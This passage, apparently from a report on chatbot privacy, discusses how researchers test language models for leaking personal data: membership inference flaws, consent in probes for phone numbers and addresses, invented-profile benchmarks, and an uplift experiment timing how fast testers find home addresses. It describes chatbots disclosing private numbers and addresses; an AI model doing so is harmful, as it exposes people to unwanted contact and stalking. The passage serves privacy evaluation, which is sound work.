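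Some earlier successes in membership inference came from flawed comparisons. If the training texts are older than the unseen ones, a program can tell them apart by their vocabulary without using the model. *On the Privacy of LLMs* tested membership inference on documents in databases that a chatbot can search, and found that success depended strongly on the dataset. When the evidence was weak, the classifier tended to answer "member", which inflated a common accuracy score.

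### Protecting people during the test

When someone asks a chatbot for a person's phone number, the chatbot's developer learns that somebody is looking for that person. LMP2 keeps users' full answers in the browser, but the developer still receives users' names and the first two characters of each answer, and participants had to agree to this. When testing for contact details, researchers should also turn off any setting that lets the developer train on the conversations. They should never type an unpublished number into a chatbot, since they can check its answers against their own list instead.

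Thornton and colleagues (2026) write in *PANOPTICON* that ethical concerns have prevented anyone from creating a public dataset of real personal details. They instead offer 67,718 prompts based on 9,674 invented profiles. Invented profiles are safer to publish, but the people they describe have no old forum posts, directory listings or reused phone numbers. Researchers could create web pages about these people to test live search, though other people's crawlers might then copy the false information.

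Testing a model with the details of people who haven't consented can reveal failures that tests with volunteers would miss. But each time the model gives out a home address, a stranger learns where someone lives. Journalists may sometimes have good reason to run such a test when a chatbot appears to be putting people in danger. That reason doesn't apply to a benchmark that developers run on every new model.

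Volunteers can consent only for themselves, but a chatbot may give the phone number of someone else with the same name. Testers should store such answers securely, delete the number after scoring, and report the error to the developer. They should publish only totals and let volunteers withdraw if the results upset them.

### Measuring harm

Researchers could ask the volunteers what happened to them as a result of the disclosures, which even a careful count doesn't show. In the LMP2 studies, participants considered 87 percent of the outputs not to be privacy violations, but 72 percent of participants wanted to be able to correct or erase what a model said about them. These figures mostly concern traits such as eye colour, so people might react very differently if a model disclosed their home address.

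None of the benchmarks described here counts the unwanted calls people receive. Volunteers could log unwanted calls and messages and ask each caller where they got the number, as the Spanish engineer in effect did. Calls that result from a chatbot's answer may be too rare for a study of a few hundred people to detect. Developers could also search their logs for answers in which a chatbot gave the same private number as the contact for several unrelated businesses.

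Researchers can't wait for stalking to happen, but they can measure how much effort a chatbot saves someone looking for an address. They could ask testers to find consenting volunteers' home addresses, randomly assigning some to use only a search engine and others to use a chatbot as well. If 8 of 40 testers succeed within ten minutes with only the search engine, and 30 of 40 do with the chatbot, the chatbot has raised the success rate from 20 to 75 percent. If both groups find the addresses in seconds, the chatbot adds very little, as the "already public" argument predicts.

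Chen and colleagues recorded the time and cost of building profiles with an agent and compared the agent with human analysts. They define a stranger's success by the number, accuracy and sensitivity of the facts found. For a stalker, one correct home address may matter more than fifty facts about someone's education, so researchers should report the time needed to find the address separately. Researchers should also run the same experiment with people trying to reach a clinic or a reporter, because a safeguard that slows a stalker may also delay a patient.
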